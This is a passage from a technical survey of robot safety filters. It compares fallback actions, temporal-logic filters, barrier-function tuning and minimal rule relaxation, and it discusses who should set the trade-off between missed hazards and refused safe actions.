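A refusal makes the robot only slightly less useful if it has something worthwhile to do instead. Cao and colleagues kept the rule and its margin fixed and changed only the fallback action.

| Fallback | Tasks completed | Runs with a hazard | Actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | none |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
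| Smallest correction that passes the test | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| First acceptable action in a fixed list | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding still reduced completed tasks by two-thirds and was no safer than retreating. It also led to ten times as many refusals, probably because an arm that stays in place keeps proposing the same rejected movement. The last two fallbacks change the original action as little as possible, which keeps the object near the edge of the forbidden region. Their success rates were higher than the rate for retreating, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable, and their hazard rates were clearly worse. The maze filters had only one fallback, braking, which may explain part of their loss of usefulness.

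*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) also finds that fallbacks matter more than choosing carefully among the robot's own proposals. Its filter simulates what a robot policy is about to do and looks for alternatives when it predicts a violation. In one set of simulated tasks, the filter lowered success from 88.0% to 83.0%, but the share of runs that were both successful and safe rose by 19.5 percentage points, because many of the successes without the filter had included a violation. Simply trying up to two fallbacks achieved most of this gain. When the filter predicted a violation, it took 5 to 8 seconds to decide, while the robot carries out each decision in 0.25 seconds, so the filter is too slow for real-time use on the hardware tested.

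No single fallback suits every situation; braking, for instance, is a poor choice if a vehicle is approaching from behind. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) therefore simulates several manoeuvres in parallel and uses one that is still safe and leaves the robot plenty of freedom. The method ran in real time on a wheeled robot and a quadrotor. Building a library that covers enough situations is still an open problem.

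### Keeping a temporal formula within reach

For a formula with deadlines, a filter must also judge whether an action leaves enough time. If a robot has to reach a charger within 60 steps, driving away from it is harmless at step 5 but may cause it to miss the deadline at step 50. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the least restrictive filter, which intervenes only when the proposed action would make the formula impossible to satisfy. This requires knowing the best robustness value still achievable after each action, which is hard to compute exactly.

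*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) describes a filter that allows an action only if a guide policy, trained to satisfy the formula, could still satisfy it afterwards. Yüksel and Aksaray tested the filter on three pretrained models that steer a simulated household robot. The robot had to find a laptop, visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. The models broke the formula in every run without the filter and satisfied it in all 200 runs of every combination with the filter, but they found the laptop less often when filtered.

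| Model | Without the filter | With the first guide | With the second guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The two guides provide the same guarantee but reduce usefulness by very different amounts. A plausible reason is that a weaker guide rules out actions that a better one could have recovered from. The guarantee assumes that the robot's position and movements are known exactly. With learned predicates, the filter would also need a safety margin, which would rule out more actions.

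Over-caution can also come from the settings of a control barrier function, which limits how fast a robot may approach the edge of a safe region. A fixed limit can slow the robot unnecessarily or conflict with the limits of its motors, leaving the controller with no valid action. In *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to adjust these settings as the robot moves. In a task with two regions to reach and two obstacles to avoid, the best robustness score rose from about 0.45 with fixed settings to 0.6 with varying ones. It reached 0.7 when training also rewarded keeping a valid action available. The score is partly an average, so an engineer can't compare it directly with an error bound.

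### Slowing down and looking again

A robot can also reduce its error during a task. *SemSafe-3DGS* (2026) describes a controller that turns the robot's camera towards uncertain parts of the map that the robot is about to enter. In one indoor test, the robot reached its goal in 74 seconds with this controller and in 103 seconds with a version that didn't seek information. The two paths were almost equally long, so the robot saved time by driving faster through space it had already checked. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) applies the same idea to monitors with limited sensing, which choose the observations most relevant to predicting future safety.

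A robot that drives more slowly can take more measurements before it reaches an obstacle. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) derives a top speed from the number of measurements the robot needs. If the robot first sees an obstacle at 6 m and needs four measurements, it can travel at most 1.5 m per measurement, or 3 m/s at two measurements per second. The calculation assumes that measurement errors are independent, but successive camera frames often share the same error.

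Looking again can be dangerous, because the robot may have to approach a person to get a better view. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) points out that more information doesn't automatically justify such a move, especially if the extra view adds little.

### Relaxing a rule by the least amount

If none of this produces a plan, the robot can stop or break a rule slightly. Stopping is not always safe. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) cites reports of robotaxis that blocked ambulances in San Francisco and Austin as examples of what can happen when no plan satisfies all of a vehicle's rules.

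Their method divides the rules into non-negotiable ones, which must keep a robustness value of at least 0, and negotiable ones. Each negotiable rule i has an allowance δᵢ, so its robustness value may fall to −δᵢ. The planner minimizes the total allowance. In the corridor, where the tightened rule requires a robustness value of 0.4 m, the smallest allowance is 0.1 m. The robot drives down the middle and obeys the original rule as long as the error is at most 0.3 m.

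The plan that relaxes the rules least is not always the safest. In one of Wu and Lyu's simulations, a car waits at a red light as an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. The plan with the smallest total relaxation edges into the emergency lane, which barely breaks the lane rule but leaves the car at risk of being hit. A second stage therefore allows somewhat larger violations and compares plans by the risk to each road user, calculated from the probability and severity of a collision and how vulnerable that person is. The plan it selects moves farther into the emergency lane and gets clear sooner.

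Halder and colleagues rank the rules instead. They tested 12 ranked rules in 1,750 traffic scenarios, with collision avoidance near the top and keeping to the schedule last. The usual method optimises one rule at a time and discards any plan that does worse on a higher one. It found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Their method combines the rounded violations into a single number, in which higher-ranked rules occupy more significant digits. In the scenarios both methods solved, the plans were almost equally good, but their method cut the average computing time from 4.9 to 0.38 seconds.

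### Who sets the exchange rate

Lowering the permitted miss rate catches more hazards but also refuses more safe actions, and the maze data give an estimate of how many. About 16.8% of the recorded actions were hazards, so 10,000 actions include about 1,680 hazards and 8,320 safe actions. Lowering the miss rate from 2% to 1% catches about 17 more hazards. With the separate encoder, it also raises the share of safe actions refused by 4.4 percentage points. That is 366 more safe actions refused, or about 22 for each extra hazard caught.

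| Change in permitted miss rate | Planner's encoder: extra refusals per hazard caught | Separate encoder: extra refusals per hazard caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 9 | 4 |
| 2% to 1% | 50 | 22 |
| 0.5% to 0.2% | 187 | 54 |

The number of extra refusals per hazard caught also depends on how common hazards are. If only one action in 1,000 were a hazard and the refusal rates stayed the same, going from 2% to 1% with the separate encoder would add about 4,400 refusals for each additional hazard caught. That may be worthwhile if the hazard is a collision with a child and the refusal is a brief pause, but not if the hazard is a scratched wall.

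Planning methods contain exchange rates too, though they are less visible. A ranking sets the most extreme rate, since no improvement on a lower rule can make up for losing one level on a higher one. A sum of allowances treats a metre of lost clearance to a cyclist and a metre of intrusion into the emergency lane as equally bad. Wu and Lyu criticise fixed rankings for ignoring context, and produce a range of plans in which reducing one risk means increasing another. Someone or something still has to choose among these plans. In their experiments, the program picked the plan closest to what the car's ordinary controller would have done, so that controller's settings determined the choice.

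Engineers are poorly placed to set the miss rate alone, because they see a stopped robot every day but rarely see a missed hazard, and they are usually not the people the robot might hit. But a regulator who demands a 0.2% miss rate without seeing the refusal curve could make the robot useless, or tempt its operators to switch the filter off. It seems better for engineers to measure the curve and for someone answerable to the people at risk to choose a point on it. Each serious kind of hazard should have its own limit, since an overall limit of 2% allowed two of the maze filters to miss more than 10% of the block hazards.

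The same person should decide in advance how far a robot may lower its required safety margin when it finds no plan. Natraj and colleagues suggest planners that adapt their risk level in such cases. In the corridor, the robot could accept a smaller margin, which would raise its chance of passing too close to a wall. Without a fixed limit, it could keep lowering the margin until some plan passed.
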